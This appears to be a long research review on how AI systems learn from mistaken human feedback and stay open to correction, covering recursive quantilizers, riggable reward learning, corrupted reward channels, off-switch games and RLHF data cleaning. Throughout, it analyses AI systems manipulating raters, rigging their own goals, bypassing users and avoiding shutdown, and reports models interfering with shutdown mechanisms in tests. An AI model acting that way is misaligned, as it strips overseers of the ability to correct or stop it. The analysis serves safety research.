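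In iterated amplification, a person makes the decisions at every stage. That may be safer, but Demski thinks it could limit what the system can do, since the method relies on people being good at breaking problems into parts. His design starts by imitating human reasoning, and people can then point out the flaws in that reasoning.

The literal stage may exclude a system that understands the rater. Suppose she labelled 1,000 answers and got 40 of them wrong before lunch. A system that copies her labels matches all 1,000, while one that understands what she meant matches only 960, so the literal rule ranks the second system lower. If more than 1% of the candidates match over 960 labels, a quantilizer that selects from the top 1% will never choose it. Her note about being too harsh doesn't help if the scoring rule ignores written comments.

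Demski's partial answer is to include in the labels many examples of people inspecting the code and step-by-step reasoning of question-answering systems and marking the systems "ok" or "bad". Candidates then earn points both for matching the rater and for judging other systems well. Also, the first generation only has to interpret the rater's feedback somewhat better than the literal rule does, so that the scoring rules it proposes are an improvement and the next generation can improve on them. Nobody has tested whether the literal stage would let through enough systems that can do this.

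Robust listening is more likely to fail at the later stages. Demski admits that a half-finished system could stop listening on important matters because it is sure that people are mistaken. The system interprets labels using its own scoring rules, so new labels may not correct the problem. To prevent this, he suggests that developers avoid running the system through many generations with little human input, and that early on they often restart training from scratch with all the new feedback included.

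Shah saw a dilemma here. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, he thought, the system can't use what it learns from early feedback to interpret later feedback better. Demski answered that restarting avoids both problems. All feedback ever given goes into one pool. After each restart, the literal stage reads the whole pool, and later generations reread it with more understanding. The best available interpretation therefore applies to all feedback, no matter when it was given.

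Demski meant only to show that a learner could logically treat old and new feedback alike and still interpret it well, not that anyone would have the resources to restart every time. Shah still thought that the earliest feedback would determine the first generation and might make a bad interpretation permanent. He said that settling the matter would take pseudocode, and the discussion ended there. Demski seems right about the logic, since a learner that restarts has no earliest feedback. But Shah's worry does apply to any system that skips the restarts because they take too many resources.

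### What repeated selection does to the risk

Quantilizers appeal to safety researchers because they guarantee a limit on the risk of catastrophe. If the trusted distribution produces a catastrophic option with probability at most c, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q, then the chance of picking a catastrophic option is at most c/q. In the worst case, all the catastrophic options land in the top fraction, where they make up a larger share than in the whole distribution. For example, if c is one in a million and q is 1%, a million typical options would include one catastrophic option. If that option ranks among the best 10,000, the quantilizer will pick it with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

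Demski's algorithms repeat the selection, and he points out that the guarantee gets worse with each round. In a naive version, the output of each round would serve as the trusted distribution for the next.

| Round | Bound on c going in | Bound on the risk coming out (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 |

After three rounds, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Gentler selection only delays this. A quantilizer that picks from the better half doubles the bound each round, so the bound reaches 100% by round 20.

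The actual risk might be far lower than the bound. Demski hoped that each generation would recognise catastrophes better than the one before, and would therefore propose safer trusted distributions. If each round added half as much risk as the last, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. But with q still at 1%, the first generation would have to propose a trusted distribution twice as safe as the one people gave it, and the second generation would have to double the safety again. Demski couldn't see how to argue that the improvement would be large enough.

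He also worried about drift. Every system after the first generation has two parents, one that supplied the scoring rule and one that supplied the trusted distribution. He thought that if either is bad enough, the result will be bad too. Suppose a system is bad exactly when at least one of its parents is bad, and 1 in 10,000 first-generation systems is bad. The share of bad systems then roughly doubles with each generation, reaching nearly 10% after ten generations and 56% after thirteen. If one good parent could always make up for a bad one, the share would instead drop to 1 in 100 million in a single generation.

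So a great deal depends on whether good systems can repair the damage bad ones do. Demski describes a basin of attraction, a region in which each generation corrects more errors than it introduces. The process stays in this region only if the trusted distributions always include a fair number of good systems and the scoring rules always contain enough sound principles to catch mistakes.

It is unclear how people could write a trusted distribution that starts there. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 random systems is competent and has the values people intended, while another 9 in 1,000 are just as competent and coherent but have different values. To find the intended ones, the quantilizer has to select roughly the top 0.1%. If the other nine would all be catastrophic, c is 0.9% and the bound is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A good scoring rule might still rank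 the nine low, but safety would then depend on the scoring rule, and people use a quantilizer because they don't trust the scoring rule that far.

In a comment on his own post, Demski proposed starting with a system that already behaves well and considering only small changes to it. The requirement on the trusted distribution would then be much easier to meet, because catastrophic changes would only have to be rare near a good system. But "small" is hard to define. A tiny change to a neural network's internals might reverse its values, so he would measure changes in its answers instead. Even then, a system could give almost all the same answers as before but recommend a scoring rule that would later reverse the system's values.

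He would also require each generation to improve on the last, perhaps in several respects at once, and stop the process when a generation can't. But earlier systems would have to judge whether later ones are safer, and he noted that one bad judgement could be catastrophic. By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

### Levels that people can't teach

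Shah mainly doubted that people could give the good process-level feedback that the design seemed to rely on at arbitrarily high levels. He thought that people who reason about reasoning often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The examples in the table of levels support his doubt. Anyone can say that an answer is bad, but the level 4 comment about the rater's colleagues takes some effort to follow, and it is hard to think of a useful comment for level 7.

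Demski replied that the system has to be able to accept feedback at any level but doesn't have to receive it. Shah asked what the point was of handling feedback that never comes, and whether Demski would be happy with a system limited to five levels if people turned out to be unable to say anything useful at level 6 or above.

Demski answered that in some scenarios such a discovery would significantly change his mind. But he had no fixed level at which he would be happy to cap feedback, and he gave several reasons why a system could learn about levels that people never comment on. Much process-level feedback isn't specific to one level. If people teach the system to reason sensibly about probabilities, or to be wary of reasoning that leads to manipulation, it can apply the lesson at every level. Feedback on one level also carries information about the next. A person who corrects a judgement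 at level 3 shows the system what good judgement at level 4 looks like, and at level 5 the system should then approve of judges who would make the same correction. Since one compact system has to answer questions about every level, he expected it to use much of the same machinery for all of them.

Demski also considered a world in which people fail at level 6 because they can't keep that many levels in mind. A system that continued the pattern would learn to be bad at level 6 too. He would teach it to ask what people would have said with more working memory, insofar as people agree that this would make them better reasoners. People's habits at one level are also some evidence of what they approve of at the next, although the system would have to learn that people don't endorse all their habits.

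I think this explains well why the design shouldn't stop at level 5. Any fixed top level would contain a rule that nobody can correct, and general lessons apply even to levels that no one mentions. It is a weaker answer to Shah's worry about quality. If people rarely comment on high levels, nearly everything the system does there is its own extrapolation, and people would struggle to notice when it goes wrong. Demski agreed that people would have to provide significant information about a significant number of levels, and that this was a significant barrier.

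Shah also asked what the design offers that ordinary learning from comparisons doesn't. Demski replied with the example of the rater and her lunch. People agree that their comparisons contain such errors, but learning from comparisons gives them no way to tell the system about them.

### Demski's "Complete Feedback"

In the later post *complete feedback*, Demski drops the quantilizers and asks what a trainer must be able to correct. The post is about corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction, and contrasts partial with complete feedback. With partial feedback, a trainer can comment only on some things, such as rewards in reinforcement learning, and the system forms its own hypotheses about everything else. With complete feedback, the trainer can make any change to the system.

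He illustrates this with logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning in which simple programs called traders bet on whether statements are true. The market prices serve as the system's beliefs, and traders who bet well gain money and influence. Complete feedback means the trainer can add any trader she wants. If she distrusts an existing trader, she can add one that works out its bets and makes the opposite ones. She can therefore act against whatever part of the system produced a bad conclusion, so she doesn't need a separate channel for process-level feedback.

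According to Demski, partial feedback always leaves some bad hypotheses that the trainer can't rule out. In reinforcement learning, one such hypothesis is that whatever the trainer will reward is good. Every reward she gives is consistent with it, even one the system manipulated her into giving. With complete feedback, she can reject the hypothesis itself. Demski presents complete feedback as necessary for safety in some sense, but far from sufficient. The trainer still has to recognise manipulative hypotheses, and one that starts with enough influence might manipulate her into strengthening it.

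With complete feedback, a system also acts on corrections that it predicts. If it expects the user to tell it soon to stay still, it stays still at once. A user who doesn't want that can plan to give a more specific instruction, such as to stay still from the time she gives the instruction until she says otherwise. Demski wants the system to accept all the feedback it has already received, but to learn to distrust future feedback that it could get only by manipulating people. He calls feedback without such interference legitimate.

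One reader replied that logical induction is about beliefs while corrigibility is about desires, and that making a system believe the sky is green is not a typical case of correcting it. The reader also thought it risky to push a system's beliefs in one direction while training it to be accurate, since the training might bypass the change. The reader made an exception for predictions that make themselves true. If a system stands up because it predicted it would, the prediction is accurate, but predicting that it would stay seated would have been just as accurate, so a trainer can choose either prediction without working against the training.

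Demski answered that beliefs have effects too, because people and machines act on them. A system that considers enough hypotheses will include some that use their predictions to pursue goals, and those predictions can be perfectly accurate. The reader suggested avoiding this by restricting the part that makes predictions to a simpler kind of model that couldn't contain such hypotheses.

The disagreement matters when feedback may be wrong. When a trainer is mistaken about a fact, the market's resistance is useful because traders who bet on the falsehood lose money as the truth comes out, so the system can recover without anyone pointing out the mistake. But the market may never settle a bet about what is good, so a mistaken correction about values could keep its influence until another person opposed it.

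None of the three posts reports code or an experiment, and nobody seems to have built any of these designs. When a reader asked for the mathematics behind *complete feedback*, Demski agreed that it needed a better write-up and said it had begun as a quick private message. He listed two open problems. One is to prove that a system can still learn well when every part of it is open to feedback. The other is to keep a system from rewriting itself to ignore feedback it considers corrupt, without giving it a reason to manipulate the people who provide the feedback. Such a rewrite would be disastrous if the system were wrong about the corruption.

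## Keeping a learner that rereads feedback open to correction

A learner that can reinterpret feedback may discount the correction it most needs. Suppose an AI assistant has correctly learned that a user calls almost everything bad before lunch. At 11:45 she notices it deleting the wrong files and tells it to stop. The reasoning it used to correct her earlier labels now gives it grounds to continue. Demski calls for robust listening to prevent this, but his designs don't guarantee it.

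A system can also influence feedback before it arrives. If a user approves nearly everything at the end of the day, an assistant that needs her approval is most likely to get it by asking then. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent that updates its values as it acts is also selecting its future values.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on a goal while still learning what it is. In its example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

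Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the parents | What the choice of parent does |
|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing, since both would give the same answer |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career |

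A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change its expected final goal. It is *uninfluenceable* if the final goal depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. When the parents agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. When their answers are independent, the process is unriggable but influenceable. When the child knows that they disagree and what each will say, the process is riggable.

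An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin flip will decide which side it plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want its own side to lose. Either way, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

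With a riggable process, an agent may give up reward to get the goal it prefers. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because the 9 points left are more than the 1 point available from the father's answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice that leaves it worse off under every goal it might learn. Any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its goals.

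They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where each move reduced the score by 0.1. One agent knew that its mother would say "banker" but walked to her and asked anyway, because only an actual answer could change its goal. It scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them and took the banker's money. It scored 4.9 under its own undecided goal and −0.1 under the goal that either parent would have given it.

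The same test applies to an assistant that collects feedback. Suppose again that the archiving plan has a 20% chance of being good, and that the assistant counts the user's "yes" or "no" as 9 to 1 evidence. The assistant also knows that if it describes the plan flatteringly, she will say yes 90% of the time, whether or not the plan is good. As before, a yes raises its estimate to 69%, and a no lowers it to 3%. By choosing the flattering description, the assistant can therefore raise its estimate from 20% to an average of 63% without learning anything about the plan.

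Rereading can prevent this. If the assistant used what it knows about flattery to interpret her answer, a yes would provide no evidence and the estimate would stay at 20%. This requires the learner to interpret people with the same model it uses to predict them. Ordinary RLHF separates interpretation from prediction, so the language model can get better at winning approval while the reward model keeps interpreting approval the same way.

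Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose developers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can rig this by writing the goal itself. If the developers instead specify the goal that person *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In the grid world, the researchers defined the right career as the one the mother would name. When the parents' answers were independent, an ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and averaged 2.45 by that standard. An agent with the corrected process walked to the mother and scored 5.0.

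The drawback is that developers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But settling so much in advance is a serious problem if no feedback is perfect. A user who sees what the assistant has done and changes her mind can't change its goal directly. Her new opinion is only evidence about what she would have written in a world without the assistant.

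### Cross-checking a corrupted signal

Making the goal a fact about the world doesn't help much if the evidence about it is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. They model this with a true reward for each situation, or state, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the robot observes.

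They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy. The robot might suspect that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the reading for cakes could be false too. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the truth can't be inferred from the evidence without an added assumption.

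So Everitt and colleagues add the assumptions that at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, that the robot can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. They then consider a Bayesian agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They show that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even though it gains nothing by fooling its own sensor. With 100 states and rewards from 0 to 1, it can lose 0.99 per step in the long run.

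The agent fails because it can see a state's reward only while it is in that state. It forms a belief about which observed reward best indicates a high true reward. If a corrupt state shows that observed reward, the agent stays there and never sees evidence against that belief.

Getting feedback about each state from other states as well fixes this. Suppose the robot knows that its readings are false in at most one of two rooms. In the kitchen it sees a reward of 0 for being there, and in the shower it sees a reward of 1 for being there. Both readings may be right, the shower may really be worth 0, or the kitchen may really be worth 1. Now suppose people in each room can also tell it about the other. If it hears "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both rooms, those values must be right, because any others would mean that both rooms gave false readings.

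If the rooms disagreed, the robot would need a third source. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn about each state from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt, its average regret falls to zero over time. With one corrupt place it needs three, and with ten it needs 21, so that most of the places are uncorrupted. Stories about human life could meet this condition because they describe situations far from where the system hears them. Careful evaluations back in the laboratory could also meet it. Watching a person's choices meets it less well, because they mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

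Cross-checking works for errors that depend on where the system is when it receives the feedback, but it can't catch a bias that raters everywhere share. Everitt and colleagues say that people's own systematic misjudgements probably call for different assumptions. Cross-checking also requires someone to know how many places are corrupt or which one is safe, and that knowledge serves as a small gold standard.

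Where cross-checking isn't possible, they suggest a quantilizer. In a simulation with 25 tiles, one of which falsely showed the maximum reward, an ordinary learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but actually earned 0.01. A quantilizer that picked at random among tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.8 observed about the same average but actually earned 0.77. It did well because good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one, which may not hold in a search through millions of possible answers.

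### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A system that learns badly is less dangerous if people can stop it. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), examines when a robot would allow this even if no special rule forced it to. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much an action is worth to her. It can act without waiting for her decision, propose the action and let her either allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

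Suppose archiving the messages is worth 10 to the user if it suits her and −20 if it doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, the result is worth 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse for a robot when the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

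People do make mistakes, and then the result depends on how sure the robot is. The paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. A fixed error rate is simpler and shows the same trade-off:

| Assistant's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the user errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the assistant bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 6.4 | 46% |
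| 90% | 7.0 | 8.5 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2% |

This is a problem for a learner that rereads feedback, because whatever it learns about people's mistakes raises its estimate of their error rate. Before lunch, the user objects to 90% of everything, so waiting for her decision is worth a tenth as much as acting at once. The assistant therefore bypasses her all morning, which by its own assumptions benefits her.

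Sometimes a system shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

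Later work weakens the result further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot know things that the person doesn't. Even when the person is perfectly rational, the robot's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown. For instance, an assistant might know that a backup exists and expect the user to stop the archiving only because she doesn't know about it. Surprisingly, letting the robot and the person communicate a limited amount can make the robot defer less. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first signals her preferences, and the robot must estimate them from the signal. When she isn't fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but the proof doesn't show that uncertainty is sufficient.

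### When disobeying serves the person better

A woman asks her robot for coffee nine mornings in a row, and on the tenth she says "tea". Bringing coffee anyway would be helpful if she misspoke, but very annoying if she wanted tea.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows a person's every order with one that treats her orders as evidence of what she wants and acts on its best estimate. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well as the first on average, and it does better unless she always gives the best order. In simulations, the second robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her anyway.

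Those results depend on the robot having the correct model. Milli and colleagues also tested robots that were missing some of the features the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, because an order given for a reason the robot can't represent looks like a mistake, and they could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still got the full benefit of its independence in the end. So a designer who is unsure what people care about should err on the side of including extra features.

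A system might also lose features it once had. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a self-modifying learner could drop concepts such as consent or deception because they seem redundant for earning reward. It would then treat corrections about consent as noise. The paper presents this as a theoretical type of failure and doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

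Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it also checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. A model with enough features nearly always would. If the robot's model often would not, it is probably missing features, and the robot stays obedient. In the simulation, this improved the robots that lacked features and did no harm to the others.

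### When the model of the person is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong inside the system, and that those are the cases the theorems leave out. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his example, a robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because both values are greater than the safe action's 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most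 1.9, so the average is at most −0.6 and she is better off without the robot.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it continues. Its remaining uncertainty about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54 gives it no reason to stop. The theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about what the person wants are correct given the evidence, and the misplaced sign violates that assumption.

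If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe action and press the button whenever the robot ignores her. That gives 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the button, the faulty robot takes it. Programmers could reward shutdown heavily, but then a working robot would shut down too. They could set the reward to make the robot indifferent to shutdown, but then even the smallest side benefit of avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's parts, would lead the robot to avoid it.

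Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. Under a few assumptions about rational preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The 2026 paper questions whether this shows that shutdown is catastrophically difficult to ensure.

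Carey also shows that the test for missing features can fail. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, it watches the person do the good one and predicts her actions perfectly, so it passes the test and then does the bad one from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it.

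People can lose control even without a programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape she wants requires her to place the next block at the side, while the other shape allows the side or the top. A side block is therefore at most 2 to 1 evidence for the shape she wants. If the robot began with 30% confidence in that shape, the block raises it to only 46%, and the robot finishes the wrong one. Placing the block on top would only confirm the robot's mistake. Once its confidence in the wrong shape exceeds two thirds, she cannot correct it.

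The remedy resembles Wentworth's communication game. The robot assumes that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when each goal has an action that both players can independently match to it. They argue that this reasoning makes a robot more responsive even if the person isn't trying to send a signal. However, their test is a toy problem with two goals, and few corrections to a chatbot will be as easy to interpret.

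### Once the system has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that, even without a programming error, a system that defers because people know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned what they know. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from about 2017, adds that a capable system would foresee this and might avoid shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then pursue the goal itself.

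In the archiving example, the assistant was willing to wait because it would learn from the user's decision whether the plan was good. But it could also block the switch, read her messages, and then decide. If the messages settle the question, reading them first is worth 7, while waiting for a user who errs 5% of the time is worth 6.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

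Making a system's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't keep it open to correction. A system that can't find out which of several goals is right will pursue a compromise between them, as though it had a single fixed goal. If it thinks people want either paperclips or staples and can never learn which, it may fill the universe with half of each. It has no reason to let people interfere, because it doesn't expect to learn anything from their behaviour.

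The objection matters only if the system's final view is wrong. If the system has learned what people want and is better at achieving it, people lose little when it stops deferring to them. The article accepts this and says that a starting point from which a system reliably learns the right values would solve most of the problem. Nobody knows how to specify one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this to be hard.

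*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more vivid version, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask about colours, but people can't use its uncertainty to persuade it to give up making paperclips. Carey's faulty robot has the same defect because it is unsure about everything except the sign.

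### Accepting corrections without relying on doubt

Some recent proposals make accepting corrections part of the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) splits every action into a version that accepts updates to the goal and one that rejects them. Both versions receive the value the action would have under the original goal if the system rejected updates, and the accepting version also receives a small bonus. If an action is worth 10, the system might get 10 for rejecting updates and 10.1 for accepting them. A detour to block a shutdown signal scores lower than the direct route, because values are already calculated as if updates won't get through. The system also looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to protect its present goal for later.

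This avoids Yudkowsky's objection because the bonus doesn't shrink as the system learns. But the system earns the same bonus for accepting a mistaken update. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which gives separate rewards for deferring to people and for keeping the switch working, proves more generally that neither openness to correction nor benefit to people guarantees the other.

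Developers could also train systems to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make openness to correction a stable tendency. Experiments show that current training doesn't always produce it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave frontier models tools, an unfinished task and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism. This doesn't show that the models were trying to preserve themselves, or that they had reinterpreted anyone's instructions.

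Developers may be able to let a learner reread some feedback but not all of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. A learner could then reinterpret labels and comments as freely as the evidence allows but take "stop" literally, even at 11:45. If the user was wrong to stop it from archiving her messages, she can start it again after lunch. The toddler's car is a harder case because stopping on a motorway may be the most dangerous thing it could do.

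## Revising feedback after a network has been trained on it

The learner that discounted a rater's pre-lunch labels still had those labels, along with its beliefs about how she produced them. A neural network, by contrast, stores only weights, the numbers that determine its output, and training turns each judgement into small changes to a great many of them.

### What training does to a judgement

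When a reward model trains on the label "A over B" under the Boltzmann model, the gradient that widens the gap between the two scores is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model already gave to that choice. This factor is 0.05 if P was 0.95, and 0.95 if P was 0.05. The same judgement can therefore count nineteen times as much, depending on which labels the model trained on first.

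A judgement is hard to take back after training because it changes how much the model learns from later ones. Suppose two raters prefer A to B, and the gap between the model's scores for A and B starts at 0. Each label adds 1 − P to the gap, where P is the probability the model currently gives to A being preferred. The first label adds 0.50, which raises P to 0.62, so the second adds only 0.38 and the gap ends at 0.88. If the first rater withdraws her judgement and the developer subtracts the 0.50 it added, the gap falls to 0.38. But a model trained on the second label alone would have had a gap of 0.50. In a real reward model, the updates from thousands of later labels depend on the first one in this way.

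A judgement about one answer also changes how a model treats other requests. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates the effects of training a model to refuse the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". The example shifted the model most strongly toward refusing requests for violent or sadistic scenes. It also shifted the model toward refusing requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and toward complying with requests about permission to use copyrighted work. Only retraining could confirm these estimates.

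Training also builds the developer's interpretation of the feedback into the network's weights. Training raised A's score because the developer took "A over B" to mean that A was better. The weights don't record that the rater chose A at 11:45, or that the form had cut off the end of B. Ordinary training therefore can't jointly infer values and interpretations, which would be ideal, so developers have to approximate that inference from outside the network.

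### Correct the record and train again

Developers who keep the original judgements can correct or delete the doubtful ones, go back to the model from before it was trained on any of the judgements, and train again. Apart from the randomness of training, this gives the network they would have had if they had used the corrected record from the start, though deciding what to correct is the hard part.

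Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic ways to clean comparison data. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the original and cleaned versions of four public datasets, then scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. One of the best methods used six public reward models and marked a comparison as suspect if more than half of them scored the answer the rater had rejected higher than the one the rater had chosen.

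| Dataset | Score with the original data | After removing suspect comparisons | After flipping their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On all four datasets, removing the suspect comparisons worked better than flipping their labels, and on three, flipping was worse than leaving the data alone. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect comparisons in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so reversing the label doesn't help. Other labels were already right, and flipping made them wrong.

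An earlier paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found that flipping the 20% of labels with the weakest estimated preference helped its reward model learn better. Yeh and Li instead tested the language model that people would use. When they flipped labels using a similar measure, the language model's score fell on three datasets and barely changed on the fourth.

Removing comparisons isn't reliably safe either. When Yeh and Li removed only the comparisons that all six reward models voted against, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF dropped from 6.32 to 3.27. Such a cautious rule probably wouldn't do so much damage if it removed only bad labels. Yeh and Li point out that these datasets have no ground truth, so they can't tell how many of the labels they removed were wrong.

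Cleaning can strengthen a bias that most raters share, as can a correction for random flips. If a confident tone leads 70% of raters to prefer the worse of two answers, the 30% of labels that look suspicious are the correct ones, and removing them leaves only labels that favor the worse answer. A committee of outside reward models helps only if its members don't share the bias.

A small set of carefully checked labels could reveal such a bias, but *CleanRM* (2026) calls learning from noisy feedback with only a few clean labels an open challenge. One reason is that error rates differ between comparisons. Nearly all raters will notice when an answer ignores an instruction, but they may disagree over whether to comfort someone or give advice.

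If a developer has kept the rating form and the full answers along with the labels, she can reread the feedback, decide how uncertain to treat it as, and retrain the network accordingly, though the network itself does not do the rereading.

### Find the judgements behind a behaviour

Developers often notice a bad behaviour first and then have to find the labels that caused it. An influence function estimates how a model's performance would change if one training label counted slightly more. To use it, a developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons. For each label i, the score is:

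influence = −(gradient of the trusted loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of label i's loss)

A gradient lists how a loss changes as each weight changes, so the last factor shows which way the label pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on all the training data curves in each direction, and its inverse accounts for how much the other labels limit that push. The first factor shows whether the resulting change makes the model better or worse on the trusted comparisons, and a positive score means that the label made it worse.

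H is too large to compute for a language model, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximated it in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 labels took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 hours for an earlier method, and calculating the scores took another 92 seconds.

One test of the method used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers. In a second test, 4.17% were flipped to favour sycophantic answers. The influence score ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time.

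Those figures are less impressive when bad labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, a developer would also have to flag 34% of the rest. The developer would then have flagged about 790 flipped labels and 4,700 others, so only one flagged label in seven would be one the researchers had flipped. Some of the others may have been wrong already. When people checked the 100 most suspicious labels in the original data, they judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. A developer who flipped all 100 of the most suspicious labels would correct 47 mistakes and introduce 38 new ones.

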